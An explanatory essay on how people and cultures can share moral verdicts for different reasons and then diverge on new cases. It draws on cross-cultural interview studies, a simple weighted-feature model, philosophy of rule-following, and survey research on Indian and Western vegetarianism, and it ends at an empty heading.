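# Moral agreement across cultures for different reasons, and why it can fail on new cases

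## What does it mean to agree on a moral verdict for different reasons?

People who agree that an act is wrong do not always agree on why. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have studied this kind of agreement. It matters in practice when people settle a question together without stating their reasons, as judges and treaty negotiators sometimes do, and as developers do when they train AI systems on human moral judgments. The agreement may hold only for the cases people have already discussed.

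A woman on her deathbed asks her son to promise that he will visit her grave every week. He promises, but after she dies he stops going because he is busy. Two neighbours, Ana and Tom, both say that he has done wrong. Ana says so because he gave his word, and Tom because a son owes that much to his mother. They will agree about any son who breaks such a promise, but if another son never promised and never visits, Tom will condemn him and Ana will not.

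Haidt, Koller and Dias presented the story of the broken promise, along with several others, to people in Brazil and the United States for their 1993 paper *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* The most common explanation from those who condemned the son was just that he broke his promise. The researchers could not classify that answer, because it might express respect for agreements, a sense of family duty, or only a rule that adults repeat to children.

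A *verdict* is a judgment that an act is wrong, permitted or required, apart from the reason for it. A *reason* is the feature of the act, or the principle, on which the verdict rests. Ana's reason is the promise, and Tom's is the tie between mother and son. *Familiar cases* are those on which people have already shown that they agree. A *separating case* is one in which their reasons support different verdicts, such as the case of the son who never promised.

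### When are two verdicts the same?

Two people who both say "wrong" may not have given the same verdict, for instance because they have different acts in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) summarises the philosopher J. David Velleman's view that communities construct the available types of action differently. On his account, members of two communities cannot straightforwardly disagree, because they have no common set of acts to disagree about. This would also prevent them from straightforwardly agreeing.

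People who judge the same act can disagree about how wrong it is and whom the judgment applies to. Haidt and colleagues asked about both. After each story, they asked whether the act was very wrong, a little wrong or perfectly OK, and whether anyone should stop or punish the person. Then they described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one of them was bad. Besides the broken promise, their main stories were about a woman cutting up an old national flag to clean her bathroom, a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, a brother and sister kissing passionately in secret, and (for adults only) a man having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The researchers wrote all five stories to describe offensive acts that harm no one.

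University students in Philadelphia called these acts wrong to some degree in 40% of cases, but they condemned a foreign custom of doing them in only 14%. For students in Recife, in northeastern Brazil, the figures were 63% and 26%. So much of what sounds like moral condemnation applied only to the students' own society. Views on punishment did not always match views on whether an act was wrong everywhere. Of all the answers to these stories, 14% treated the act as wrong everywhere but opposed any interference, while 12% favoured interference but accepted that other countries might do things differently. A survey that recorded only whether people called an act wrong would count all these people as agreeing.

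Whether two people agree also depends on what a moral verdict reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a simple subjectivism, on which calling an act wrong only reports the speaker's own disapproval. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says it is permitted, they do not contradict each other on this view, since both reports can be true. Critics object that the view implies that plain cases of moral disagreement are not disagreements. It creates a similar problem for agreement, because Ana and Tom would each be describing their own state of mind and would share no judgment about the son.

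### Shared verdicts and shared principles

In the simplest pattern, people share both the verdict and the reason. A likely example is another of the stories, in which a girl who wants a swing pushes a boy off it and hurts him. In all twelve groups that Haidt and colleagues interviewed, the most common response was that this is wrong everywhere and that someone should stop or punish her. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argues that even young children see the harm in such an act and condemn it for that reason. If everyone does so, there is no case in which different reasons would lead them to different verdicts, but the matching verdicts alone do not establish that they share the reason.

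Ana and Tom share a verdict but differ in their reasons. Indian and Western vegetarians, who refuse the same food, may be another example.

People who disagree about a moral verdict may also do so for different reasons. They may hold different principles, or they may share a principle but be judging different things. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker used this distinction in a 1939 critique of ethical relativism. Relativists had cited the variety of moral codes as proof that nothing in morality is constant, and Duncker asked whether the people who disagreed were judging the same thing. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (2003) retells his example of lending at interest, which was condemned as the sin of usury in biblical times and is routine today. Borrowers then were mostly people in desperate need, whereas under capitalism they borrow to invest and can fairly share the profit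 with the lender. Duncker concluded that there were "two different meanings of money-lending each of which receives its specific valuation". The principle, roughly that one should not exploit need, could have stayed the same.

Solomon Asch argued in 1952 that a relativist would have to show that people evaluate the identical situation in opposed ways, not just that they hold different beliefs about it. A case from the Indian town of Bhubaneswar shows how easily the two get confused. People there held that a widow must not eat fish, and Americans took this for an arbitrary convention. According to Haidt and colleagues, Turiel and two co-authors pointed out that people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates sexual appetite, and that a widow who ate it would therefore act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. An American who believed the same might well object too, for the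 ordinary reason that people should not wrong their spouses.

Duncker's point about disagreement was that people can share a principle and still reach opposite verdicts because their beliefs differ. It also applies to agreement: people can reach the same verdict from different principles or different understandings of the act, and nobody will notice while their verdicts match.

The philosopher Richard Brandt went to the Hopi, a people of the American Southwest, partly to find out whether a moral dispute can survive when both sides hold the same factual beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* gives his best-known example. Hopi children tied captured birds to strings and played with them roughly, the birds seldom survived long, and nobody objected. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, but his informants did not believe that animals feel no pain or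 that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded in 1954 that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude", which is a disagreement in both verdict and principle.

His conclusion rests on failing to find an explanation, which is weaker than ruling one out. Michele Moody-Adams has used Duncker's point against him, arguing that if every practice takes its meaning from its own culture, an outsider can never be sure that both sides are judging the same act. The encyclopedia replies that this would be equally a problem for those who claim deep moral agreement, since they couldn't cite ethnography either, and that careful interviewing can establish more than she allows. That seems right. Duncker's question should be asked of each case, and sometimes an interviewer can answer it, as with the widow and the fish.

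### Words for kinds of reason

The anthropologist Richard Shweder proposed three broad families of moral reasons, which researchers can use to compare reasons across societies. The *ethics of autonomy* covers harm, rights, justice and freedom of choice. The *ethics of community* covers duty, respect, authority and the obligations of a person's role. The *ethics of divinity* covers purity, sanctity and the degradation of a person's spiritual nature. Ana's reason fits best under autonomy and Tom's under community.

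Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others built on Shweder's work, uses a finer list. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) lists its five original headings as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with liberty as a tentative sixth. Its proponents also claim that these correspond to evolved psychological mechanisms, but one can use the headings without accepting that claim.

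Neither list is specific enough to identify a person's actual reason. One person may object to an act because it hurts someone and another because the victim did not consent. Both reasons count as autonomy, yet the two people will disagree about a man who harms himself willingly. Researchers also have to choose how to sort explanations. When Haidt and colleagues applied Shweder's scheme to people's explanations of their judgments, they counted any mention of harmful consequences as autonomy. Among the adults, 31% of explanations fell under autonomy, 24% under community and 12% under divinity. Another 11% just restated the norm ("Because it's wrong to eat your dog"), and 22% fit no category, so the researchers could not assign about a third of the explanations to any kind of reason.

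### Stated and operative reasons

A person's *stated reason* is the one they give when asked. Their *operative reason* is the feature of the case that would change their verdict if it were different, whether or not they mention it. To learn whether the promise is operative for Ana, one can remove it from the story and ask for her verdict again.

Removing one feature at a time can miss reasons that matter. Someone who cares about both promises and what sons owe their mothers will still condemn the son when only one of these features is removed. The test would then suggest that neither matters, even though each is enough by itself for them to condemn him. Finding this out requires removing both at once.

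Haidt and colleagues interviewed 360 people in Recife, in the richer southern Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, and in Philadelphia. Half were adults aged 19 to 26 and half were children aged 10 to 12, and each city's sample included a higher and a lower social class. They asked for a verdict on each act, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the person. They then checked whether the answers about harm or about being bothered more closely matched the judgment that the act is wrong everywhere. In the four mostly permissive groups, which were the students in all three cities and the richer Philadelphia children, the answers about harm matched the judgment in 66% of cases and the answers about being bothered in 55%. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56% for harm and 70% for being bothered. The remaining group, the richer children of Porto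 Alegre, was split. Haidt and colleagues took these results as a sign that moral judgment follows perceived harm in some groups and felt offence in others.

Two yes-or-no answers will often match just because both are usually "no", so the matching rates are weak evidence on their own. The students seldom named a victim and seldom called an act wrong everywhere. A rough calculation from the averages published for the three student groups gives how often the answers would match if they were unrelated: about 59% of the time for harm and 47% for being bothered. That gap is as large as the reported one. For the poorer adults, the same calculation gives 47% for harm and 55% for being bothered, so the order reverses there too. The calculation leaves out the children and ignores differences between the stories.

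Another of their analyses holds up better. The researchers kept only the cases in which a person had said both that the act hurt nobody and that it would be bothersome to see. The poorer Philadelphia adults judged the act wrong everywhere in 60% of these cases, and the Philadelphia students in 10%. In Recife the figures were 76% and 33%. Differences in whether people saw harm or were bothered cannot explain these gaps, because everyone in the comparison had given the same answers on both points. The groups seem to differ in whether they accept offence, disrespect or the breach of a norm as sufficient ground for condemnation. The interviewers never altered the stories, though, so people's actual reason for condemning the act remains an inference.

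People can also come up with reasons after they have reached a verdict. One child condemned the woman who cut up the flag and then suggested, hesitantly, that the flag might clog the drain. Haidt and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when people condemn incest between consenting adults and then cite the genetic dangers of inbreeding. They point to experiments in which the psychologist Paul Rozin and his co-workers told people that the cockroach in a glass of juice was fully sterile. People still refused to take a sip, even though there was no risk of disease. Psychologists call the moral counterpart of this refusal *moral dumbfounding*, in which people have a strong moral reaction but cannot find a principle that explains it.

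When someone loses the argument for a moral verdict but keeps the verdict, the reason they gave was probably not its only basis. That reason may still have played a part, alongside a second one they haven't managed to put into words. Some people may also not believe the experimenter's assurance that there is no danger.

Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011), in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, trace the move from Lawrence Kohlberg, who graded people's moral development by their justifications, to later theories in which rapid intuition produces moral judgments and justifications are more or less irrelevant. They think the newer theories miss something, because a morality built on duties and one built on rights can lead people to reason differently. A person's stated reason is arguably decent evidence of what their community accepts as a justification, but poorer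 evidence of what would change their mind. The same caution applies to the reasons that language models state.

### Whose reason is it?

People in the same culture can condemn an act for different reasons. In the interviews, Philadelphia students gave autonomy reasons 59% of the time, while poorer adults in the same city did so 16% of the time. Students in Recife, at 37%, were closer to the Philadelphia students than those poorer adults were. Haidt and colleagues found larger differences between classes than between cities on most measures, and they warned that research on students alone would exaggerate how similar the world's moralities are.

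"Class" is a loose label here. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were White and all the poorer ones were Black, and the groups also differed in religion and schooling, so we can't tell which of these differences produced the gap. Even among the Philadelphia students, the most uniform group of adults in the study, four in ten explanations did not appeal to autonomy.

Reasons also vary within a single person. Sachdeva and colleagues cite research in Taiwan in which people's scores on Kohlberg's scale could change depending on whether they considered a dilemma as a son or as a father. They also cite Carol Gilligan's argument that women and men at the same level of moral maturity may justify their judgments very differently. Bentahila and colleagues add that individuals do not passively adopt their culture's dominant view and may choose to distance themselves from it.

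A culture's reason is therefore an average over its members, whose reasons sometimes differ as much as Ana's and Tom's. If most people in one town reason like Ana and most in another reason like Tom, people in both towns will condemn the son who broke his promise. But they will disagree about the son who never made one, both between the towns and within each town.

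## Why can groups that agree on familiar cases disagree on a new one?

Ana and Tom disagree about the son who never promised because his case has the feature Tom cares about and lacks the one Ana cares about. The same can happen with any two features, and a small model shows when. In the model, each group has a rule that takes a description of an act's features and returns "wrong" or "permitted".

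Suppose a man leads away his neighbour's goat. Let *h* be 1 if the act harms the owner and *c* be 1 if it breaks custom, with each 0 otherwise. Group A condemns the act when 0.8*h* + 0.2*c* is more than 0.5, and Group B condemns it when 0.2*h* + 0.8*c* is more than 0.5. An ordinary theft harms the owner and breaks custom, so both sums are 1 and both groups condemn the man. If he buys the goat at a fair price, both sums are 0 and neither group objects.

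Suppose custom lets a nephew take his uncle's animals without asking, and a nephew takes his uncle's only goat. The uncle is worse off, but the nephew has broken no custom. Group A's sum is 0.8 and group B's is 0.2, so only A condemns the nephew. Or suppose a man breaks custom by taking a goat without asking, but its owner could no longer feed it and was about to turn it loose. The owner is no worse off, so A's sum is 0.2 and B's is 0.8, and only B condemns the man.

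Other groups might use the same two features differently. Group C thinks either one is enough to make an act wrong (0.6*h* + 0.6*c* > 0.5), and group D thinks it takes both (0.4*h* + 0.4*c* > 0.5).

| Case | A (mainly harm) | B (mainly custom) | C (either is enough) | D (both needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary theft (*h* = 1, *c* = 1) | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Fair purchase (*h* = 0, *c* = 0) | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
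| Nephew's custom (*h* = 1, *c* = 0) | wrong | permitted | wrong | permitted |
| Unwanted goat (*h* = 0, *c* = 1) | permitted | wrong | wrong | permitted |

Group C agrees with A about the nephew and with B about the unwanted goat, while Group D does the reverse. C and D care about the same two considerations but disagree about both cases, so a researcher who only asked them which considerations matter might find no difference between them.

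A group with weights of 0.51 on harm and 0.49 on custom gives the same four verdicts as group A. A group with 0.49 on harm and 0.51 on custom has almost the same priorities as the first, but the two disagree on both separating cases. When features are all-or-nothing, we can tell from a group's verdicts which features can make an act wrong on their own, but not how much the group cares about each.

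How often A and B agree also depends on which kinds of taking are common in their village. If 98 of every 100 takings are ordinary thefts or fair purchases, they agree 98% of the time. If more nephews start using their privilege, that percentage drops, even though A and B haven't changed their views.

Psychologists have studied this effect in the laboratory, mostly with judgments that are not moral. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, review a line of experiments that Kenneth Hammond began in 1965. The experimenter first trains two people separately to rely on different cues for the same kind of problem. The two then work on new problems together without knowing that their training differed. Each gives an answer, and if they disagree, they discuss the problem until they settle on a joint answer. Each then privately reconsiders. Berndt Brehmer reported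 in 1975 that pairs agreed more when the cues were correlated with each other, even though their policies for weighing the cues had converged less. This is probably because correlated cues let each person get good answers with little change to their old policy. Unlike the laboratory pairs, people judging a theft seldom learn the correct answer afterwards, so they often lack this reason to revise their policies.

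Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, derived a general formula for how closely two judges' answers will match. The formula depends on the number of cues, the correlation between them, how much the judges differentiate between cues, the weights they attach to them, and how unreliable the judges are. The correlation between the cues was central. Two judges may therefore agree closely because of the cases they were given rather than because they think alike.

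### How little the familiar cases settle

With three yes-or-no features, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. A rule assigns one of two verdicts to each case, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each case a group judges rules out half of the remaining rules, so 16 still fit after four cases. For any unjudged case, eight of these rules condemn it and eight permit it. If nothing else favours one rule over another, the first four verdicts don't help predict the fifth.

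Most of those rules are silly. Let the third feature be whether the man acts in secret, and suppose that harm and breach of custom have always gone together. The four familiar cases are then a harmful breach and a harmless, customary act, each done openly or secretly. Everyone has condemned the harmful breaches and permitted the rest. Under one of the 16 surviving rules, the nephew does wrong if he takes the goat openly but not if he takes it secretly. It seems fair to exclude any rule on which adding harm, a breach or secrecy makes a wrong act permissible, which leaves nine. If secrecy makes no difference, four are left, the rules of groups A, B, C and D.

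The village could try any number of goat thieves without learning which of the four rules its judges follow, because all four rules lead to the same verdict when an act both causes harm and breaks custom.

Nelson Goodman found a similar problem in Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reconstruct qualities such as colours using only which experiences resemble one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, if green only ever appears together with black, the method finds a class of black things but no separate class of green ones. Goodman called this the "constant companionship difficulty".

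*Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as *grue* if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two generalisations predict different colours for the next emerald. A good generalisation must therefore do more than fit the cases observed so far. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in many more past predictions. Entrenchment would eliminate the rule about the sneaking nephew, but it would not decide between harm and custom, because people have long used both to judge new acts, and one community may have relied more on harm and another more on custom.

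Saul Kripke's puzzle about following a rule, which he drew from Wittgenstein, concerns a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and now adds 68 and 57 to get 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum she has done fits both. Kripke thought the suggestion wild, but he asked which fact about her could rule it out. He argued that how she is disposed to answer doesn't settle the question, because one can redefine quus to match addition for every pair of numbers small enough for her to add and differ from it after that.

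In the goat example, his question is whether group A already has a rule about the nephew before anyone has thought of such a case. Perhaps it has none, and its members will decide when the case comes up. A and B would then be starting a new disagreement rather than uncovering an old one, and it would be wrong to say that their earlier agreement hid a difference in reasons.

The moral problem remains even if we set Kripke's sceptic aside. Quus is a contrived rival to addition, whereas harm and custom are both ordinary reasons for objecting to a theft. Asking the villagers about the nephew also gives decent evidence of which reason they rely on, even if it would not satisfy a sceptic about meaning.

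### When features come in degrees

Harm and breaches of custom usually vary in seriousness. Suppose each case gets a score for both, and that across the cases people meet, the scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve), with means of zero and a correlation of *r*. Group A looks only at harm and condemns any case that scores above zero. Group B does the same with custom. The groups disagree in a share of cases equal to arccos(*r*)/π, where arccos(*r*) is the angle in radians whose cosine is *r*.

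This is Sheppard's formula, which *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves geometrically. The proof represents each case as a point on a plane, scaled so that the points spread equally in every direction around a centre. Each group's rule is a straight line through the centre, with the acts it condemns on one side. The two lines cross at an angle of arccos(*r*). The groups disagree about the points in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together take up arccos(*r*)/π of all directions.

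At a correlation of 0.95, the angle is about 18 degrees and the groups disagree in 10% of cases. They disagree in 33% of cases at a correlation of 0.5, and in 50% at 0, the same rate as if each group decided by tossing a coin. Even to reduce disagreement to 1%, the correlation would have to be about 0.9995.

Few people care about only one thing, so the second and third columns of figures below show the same calculation for groups that give some weight to both features. In the second column, each group puts 80% of its weight on its favourite feature and 20% on the other. In the third, the split is 60% to 40%.

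| Correlation between features | Each group uses only its own feature | 80/20 weights | 60/40 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% disagreement | 6% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 21% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 34% | 13% |

When features are graded, groups agree much more often if each gives even minor weight to the other's reason. Groups with 60/40 and 40/60 weights agree 87% of the time even when the features are uncorrelated. If the features are all-or-nothing, the same groups disagree on every case that separates the two features. Describing acts as simply harmful or harmless can therefore make groups look further apart than they are.

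If the correlation stays the same, these disagreements are mostly about borderline acts, so an extreme case won't necessarily divide the groups. For example, if the correlation is 0.95 and each group uses a single feature, group A condemns an act that is a tenth of a standard deviation above zero for harm, while group B has a 38% chance of permitting it. For an act a full standard deviation above zero, that chance is about 0.1%.

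### Do moral theories come apart at the extremes?

A popular argument that groups can agree on familiar cases but disagree on a new one builds on a statistical point from Gregory Lewis (2014), writing as Thrasymachus. In *Why the tails come apart*, he asks why the tallest people are not the best basketball players and the fastest servers are not the best tennis players, although height and serving speed clearly help. Lewis thinks this pattern is too common to be explained by too much of a good thing doing harm.

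He imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. Perhaps ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, too few for any of them to be likely to be even two above average in conscientiousness. About 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and that group is much more likely to include someone who is also two above in conscientiousness. That person's total of five is higher than the total of four for someone who is four above in intelligence and average in conscientiousness, so the richest person will probably not be the most intelligent. On a scatter plot of wealth against intelligence, the points form an ellipse whose highest point is not the one furthest to the right.

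Lewis also gives a rule for how far expectations should shrink. At a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on one trait will on average be two above on the other. (He calls the 0.5 an "R-square", but the calculation needs the correlation itself.)

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, applied this to concepts, beginning with happiness. If researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the Scandinavian countries come out happiest. If they ask about positive emotions, Latin American countries do, and if they ask how meaningful life is, African countries do. A child learns the word "happy" from easy examples, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples don't determine which measure the word refers to, so two people might learn slightly different concepts and never notice. Both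 would say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they could disagree about whether it is happier than Finland.

Alexander thinks that people acquire morality in much the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because any theory that denied this would have seemed implausible. But each theory, taken to its limit, recommends something that the others find absurd. In his examples, the utilitarian would fill the universe with drugged rats, and the religious believer would spend eternity singing hymns inside enormous jewelled cubes.

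The statistics support only one of the two claims mixed together here, that the groups are less likely to agree about which act is the very worst or the very best. If harm and breach of custom have a correlation of 0.95, an act among the worst 1% for harm has about a two-in-three chance of being among the worst 1% for breach of custom. For the worst one in a million, the chance is only a little over 40%. The formula for the limit in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* implies that the chance shrinks towards zero as the acts become more extreme, for any positive correlation below 1. So two groups that each try to find the best possible world will probably choose different ones, and Alexander's examples are about this kind of question.

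But one group won't necessarily condemn what the other thinks best. As long as the correlation holds, an act that scores extremely well on one feature will very probably score well on the other too. Alexander noted that the person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, whereas a universe of blissful nervous tissue is abominable from a religious point of view, not second best. He therefore replaced the ellipse with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, on which several lines share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the region. In terms of the model, the lines separate when the features are no longer correlated, which requires a different kind of case and not just an extreme one.

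Alexander offers no data on moral judgments, and he overstates how much people agree in everyday life. Haidt and Brandt found disagreement about eating a dead pet and playing roughly with a captured bird, which are hardly extreme acts. Alexander's explanation also assumes that everyone learned from much the same examples, which is more plausible within a society than between societies. His claim would also be circular if "ordinary life" just means wherever people agree. A safer claim is that agreement is likely to extend to cases in which the relevant features still occur together as they did in the cases people learned from.

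The argument also applies to one person. Alexander describes his own morality as an attempt to follow all the train lines at once, so every option seems repugnant to him where they diverge. Group C is in the same position if it must choose between harming someone and breaking a custom, because it condemns both.

### How agreement ends

Disagreement arises most directly when a new case separates features that used to occur together. For most of history, someone who took another person's property without permission also left the owner without it, but someone who copies a song on a computer without permission leaves the owner still holding the original. Until such copying was possible, people who objected to theft because of the owner's loss and people who objected to taking without permission had no reason to notice their difference. A change in custom can also separate features, as with the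 nephew, and so can an experimenter who writes a story with one feature removed. One reader of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* argued that technology is the main reason moralities diverge, because it keeps making acts possible that earlier norms never had to cover.

Two groups that have always shared a verdict and a reason can still disagree when a new case has a feature that no earlier case had. Suppose that all the goats have belonged to neighbours, and then a foreign company buys the herd. Neither group has ever had to decide whether it matters that the owner is a distant stranger. Even if they had judged all eight combinations of the three earlier features, leaving only one possible rule, a fourth yes-or-no feature would add eight unjudged cases and bring the number of possible rules back to 256.

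Groups can also disagree when a quantity grows large enough to outweigh one group's reason but has no bearing on the other's. Suppose two groups agree that it is wrong to take someone's fishing boat without permission for a small benefit. Group A weighs the owner's loss against the good done, so it may forgive the theft if it saves a hundred people from drowning. Group B asks only whether custom allows strangers to take boats, so the number of people saved makes no difference to its judgment.

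Finally, one group may abandon a belief that supported its verdict. Suppose one family in Bhubaneswar objects to a widow eating fish because they believe it will arouse her, while another objects only because widows have never eaten it. If the first family stops believing that fish will arouse her, only they lose their reason to object. The families may then disagree about a familiar case because one of them now sees the same act differently.

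People who share a reason may still disagree on a new case because they apply it inconsistently. The experiments that Dhami and Olsson review include pairs whose policies grew more alike while their answers still conflicted, because each person dropped the old policy faster than they learned to apply the new one. In that literature, the agreement between two people is roughly the similarity of their policies multiplied by each person's consistency in applying their own. If two people have identical policies but each has a consistency of only 0.8, their answers correlate at 0.64. If two perfectly consistent people weight two features 80/20 and 20/80, their answers correlate at 0.98 when the features correlate at 0.95. So people who share a reason can agree less often than people who don't, and a single surprising verdict is poor evidence of whether people share a reason.

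### When agreement lasts

Agreement carries over to new cases that resemble the old ones in the features that matter to each group. Two thefts can look alike to an outsider but differ in the only respect that group B cares about. The lecture slides *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* raise a related problem about moral intuition, quoting the psychologist Robin Hogarth's advice to trust intuition when past experience is representative of the situation and has come with plenty of valid feedback. Nobody knows exactly which moral situations meet that condition, and some that seem ordinary may not. The slides are about whether intuitions are reliable, not whether people share them, but anyone predicting that two groups will keep agreeing has the same trouble telling whether a case is really familiar.

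Agreement is more likely to last if something keeps harm and breach of custom together. If the village elders forbid whatever turns out to hurt people, they will soon forbid a new kind of harm too, and groups A and B will disagree only until then. If harm and breach of custom coincided by accident, a single invention or a change of ruler might separate them permanently.

Agreement also lasts longer if each group holds both reasons, but groups C and D show that they must also combine the reasons in the same way. Two groups will agree about the nephew and the unwanted goat if both treat either feature alone as enough, or if both require the two features together. Two different reasons might also pick out the same acts in every possible situation, and then no separating case would exist.

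Some people would rather avoid cases where moral views disagree than argue about them. One of Alexander's readers suggested that a sensible aim is to keep the world one in which familiar moral rules still work. Another proposed a cautious way to choose between unfamiliar options. Each moral theory is expressed as a scale of better and worse outcomes, and the scales are adjusted to roughly match on ordinary cases. The procedure then selects the option whose lowest expected score on any scale is highest. This would avoid outcomes that are good according to one theory and abominable according to another. But someone still has to decide which theories to include, and a single theory that scores every change as terrible could block all change.

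## Do Indian and Western vegetarians avoid meat for the same reasons?

Indian and Western vegetarians both avoid meat, but most came to do so in different ways. Western vegetarians usually grew up eating meat and later gave it up, often out of concern for animals. Most Indian vegetarians grow up in families that already avoid it, and Hindu tradition has mainly treated meat as polluting the person who eats it. In *Compassion and contamination. Cultural differences in vegetarianism*, Ruby, Heine and colleagues (2013) examined whether these different backgrounds are reflected in what vegetarians value today.

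The researchers compared vegetarians with omnivores (people who also eat meat) from the same country. They were wary of comparing countries directly because people rate themselves against those around them, so the same score can mean different things in different places.

### What sets vegetarians apart

For their first study, Ruby and colleagues recruited 159 Americans of European descent and 113 Indians through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants rated 20 statements about animals, such as that it is cruel to use them in rodeos and circuses, for a total score between 20 and 100. American vegetarians averaged 80.3 and American omnivores 64.3. Indian vegetarians averaged 65.1 and Indian omnivores 61.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

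Only 14 of the Americans were vegetarians, compared with 47 of the Indians. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives 95% ranges for the gap between vegetarians' and omnivores' concern for animals of about 7 to 25 points among Americans and about −1 to 7 points among Indians. The American gap is therefore probably larger, but how much larger is unclear. Indian vegetarians may well care a little more about animals than Indian omnivores do.

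The participants also rated, from 1 to 4, how much animal welfare mattered to them when they chose food. American vegetarians averaged 3.34 and omnivores 2.50, while Indian vegetarians averaged 3.07 and omnivores 2.83. If these scores can be compared across countries, Indian vegetarians were also concerned about animals, but differed less from omnivores because Indian omnivores shared much of that concern. A concern that vegetarians share with omnivores can still be part of why they avoid meat, but comparing the two groups would not show this.

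The second study had 828 participants in four samples. Two of the samples were Indian, one from Mechanical Turk and one from a small university in the southern state of Karnataka. Participants rated their agreement with four statements about meat, such as "Eating meat is spiritually polluting", from −4 to 4. They also rated, from 1 to 6, how relevant the five concerns of moral foundations theory (purity, authority, loyalty to one's ingroup, harm and fairness) are to deciding whether something is wrong. The table gives the vegetarians' average minus the omnivores' average in each sample.

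| Sample (number of vegetarians) | Meat pollutes | Purity | Authority | Ingroup | Harm | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-Canadians (15) | +1.54 | −0.21 | −0.24 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.18 |
| Euro-Americans (21) | +1.75 | −0.47 | −0.45 | +0.07 | +0.41 | +0.51 |
| Indians, online (72) | +3.10 | +0.53 | +0.42 | +0.51 | +0.92 | +0.59 |
| Indians, Karnataka (104) | +5.30 | +2.11 | +1.96 | +1.73 | +1.95 | +1.30 |

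As Ruby and colleagues had predicted, purity, authority and ingroup mattered more to vegetarians than to omnivores in both Indian samples but in neither Western sample. Harm also mattered more to Indian vegetarians than to Indian omnivores, and the difference was larger than the researchers had expected. In the online Indian sample, vegetarians and omnivores differed more on harm than on purity.

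Ruby and colleagues suggest that this concern about harm may not extend to animals, since the first study found no clear difference there. The questionnaire asks whether "someone" was harmed, which most people would take to mean a person. But the purity questions also ask what "someone" did and don't mention meat. If this wording is a reason to doubt that harm explains the Indian diet, it is equally a reason to doubt that purity does.

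The statements about pollution are better evidence because they are about meat itself. On average, Indian vegetarians agreed with them (1.34 online and 2.69 in Karnataka), while vegetarians in Canada and the United States disagreed (−1.73 and −1.41). The Canadian and American vegetarians disagreed less strongly than omnivores in the same countries.

Some of the Indian gap may be due more to religion than to diet. About a quarter of the online Indian sample and a fifth of the Karnataka sample were Christian or Muslim. Pew Research Center's *Religion and food* (2021) puts the share of vegetarians at 10% among Indian Christians and 8% among Indian Muslims, so most of these participants were probably omnivores. If so, Ruby and colleagues were partly comparing Hindus with non-Hindus. The Karnataka vegetarians also rated everything in the table higher than the omnivores did, perhaps because they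 take morality more seriously in general or just tend to choose high numbers.

Ruby and colleagues conclude that people follow the same diet because of very different moral principles. Their results make this plausible, but they didn't ask participants why they avoided meat or vary the food to see what would change their minds. A child in a vegetarian family may learn from her parents both to avoid meat and to think of it as polluting, and she might still avoid it even if she stopped believing it was polluting.

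### Different reasons within India

Pew Research Center found that 39% of Indian adults call themselves vegetarians. The true figure may be lower, since Pew let people decide what "vegetarian" means. Official data for 2014, cited by Shankar (2020), classed 72% of men and 71% of women as meat-eaters. Among Hindus, the share who call themselves vegetarians ranges from 18% in the east to 71% in the north. It is also higher among those who call religion very important (46%, against 33% of other Hindus) and among General Category Hindus (53%) than among those from lower castes (40%).

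*The Multi-Generational Kitchen*, a 2026 report by Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, describes how upper-caste Hindus have used purity norms to condemn the diets of lower castes and minorities as immoral. As a result, some Indians see vegetarianism more as a way to defend rank than as kindness to animals. A vegetarian could therefore cite purity as her reason for avoiding meat when her actual reason is her caste's standing.

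Jains, 92% of whom are vegetarians, have another reason to avoid meat, which is their religion's emphasis on *ahimsa*, or non-harming. Many also avoid root vegetables (two-thirds told Pew they eat none), because pulling up the root destroys the whole plant, which Jain theology considers a form of violence. This principle covers more than the Western concern about harm. A British vegetarian who cares about animal suffering would see nothing wrong with eating an onion. Jains made up only 0.4% of India's population in the 2001 census, and Ruby and colleagues did not report on them separately. About half of Hindu vegetarians also avoid root vegetables, though we can't tell from the survey figures whether they do so for the plant's sake.

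### Foods that separate harm from pollution

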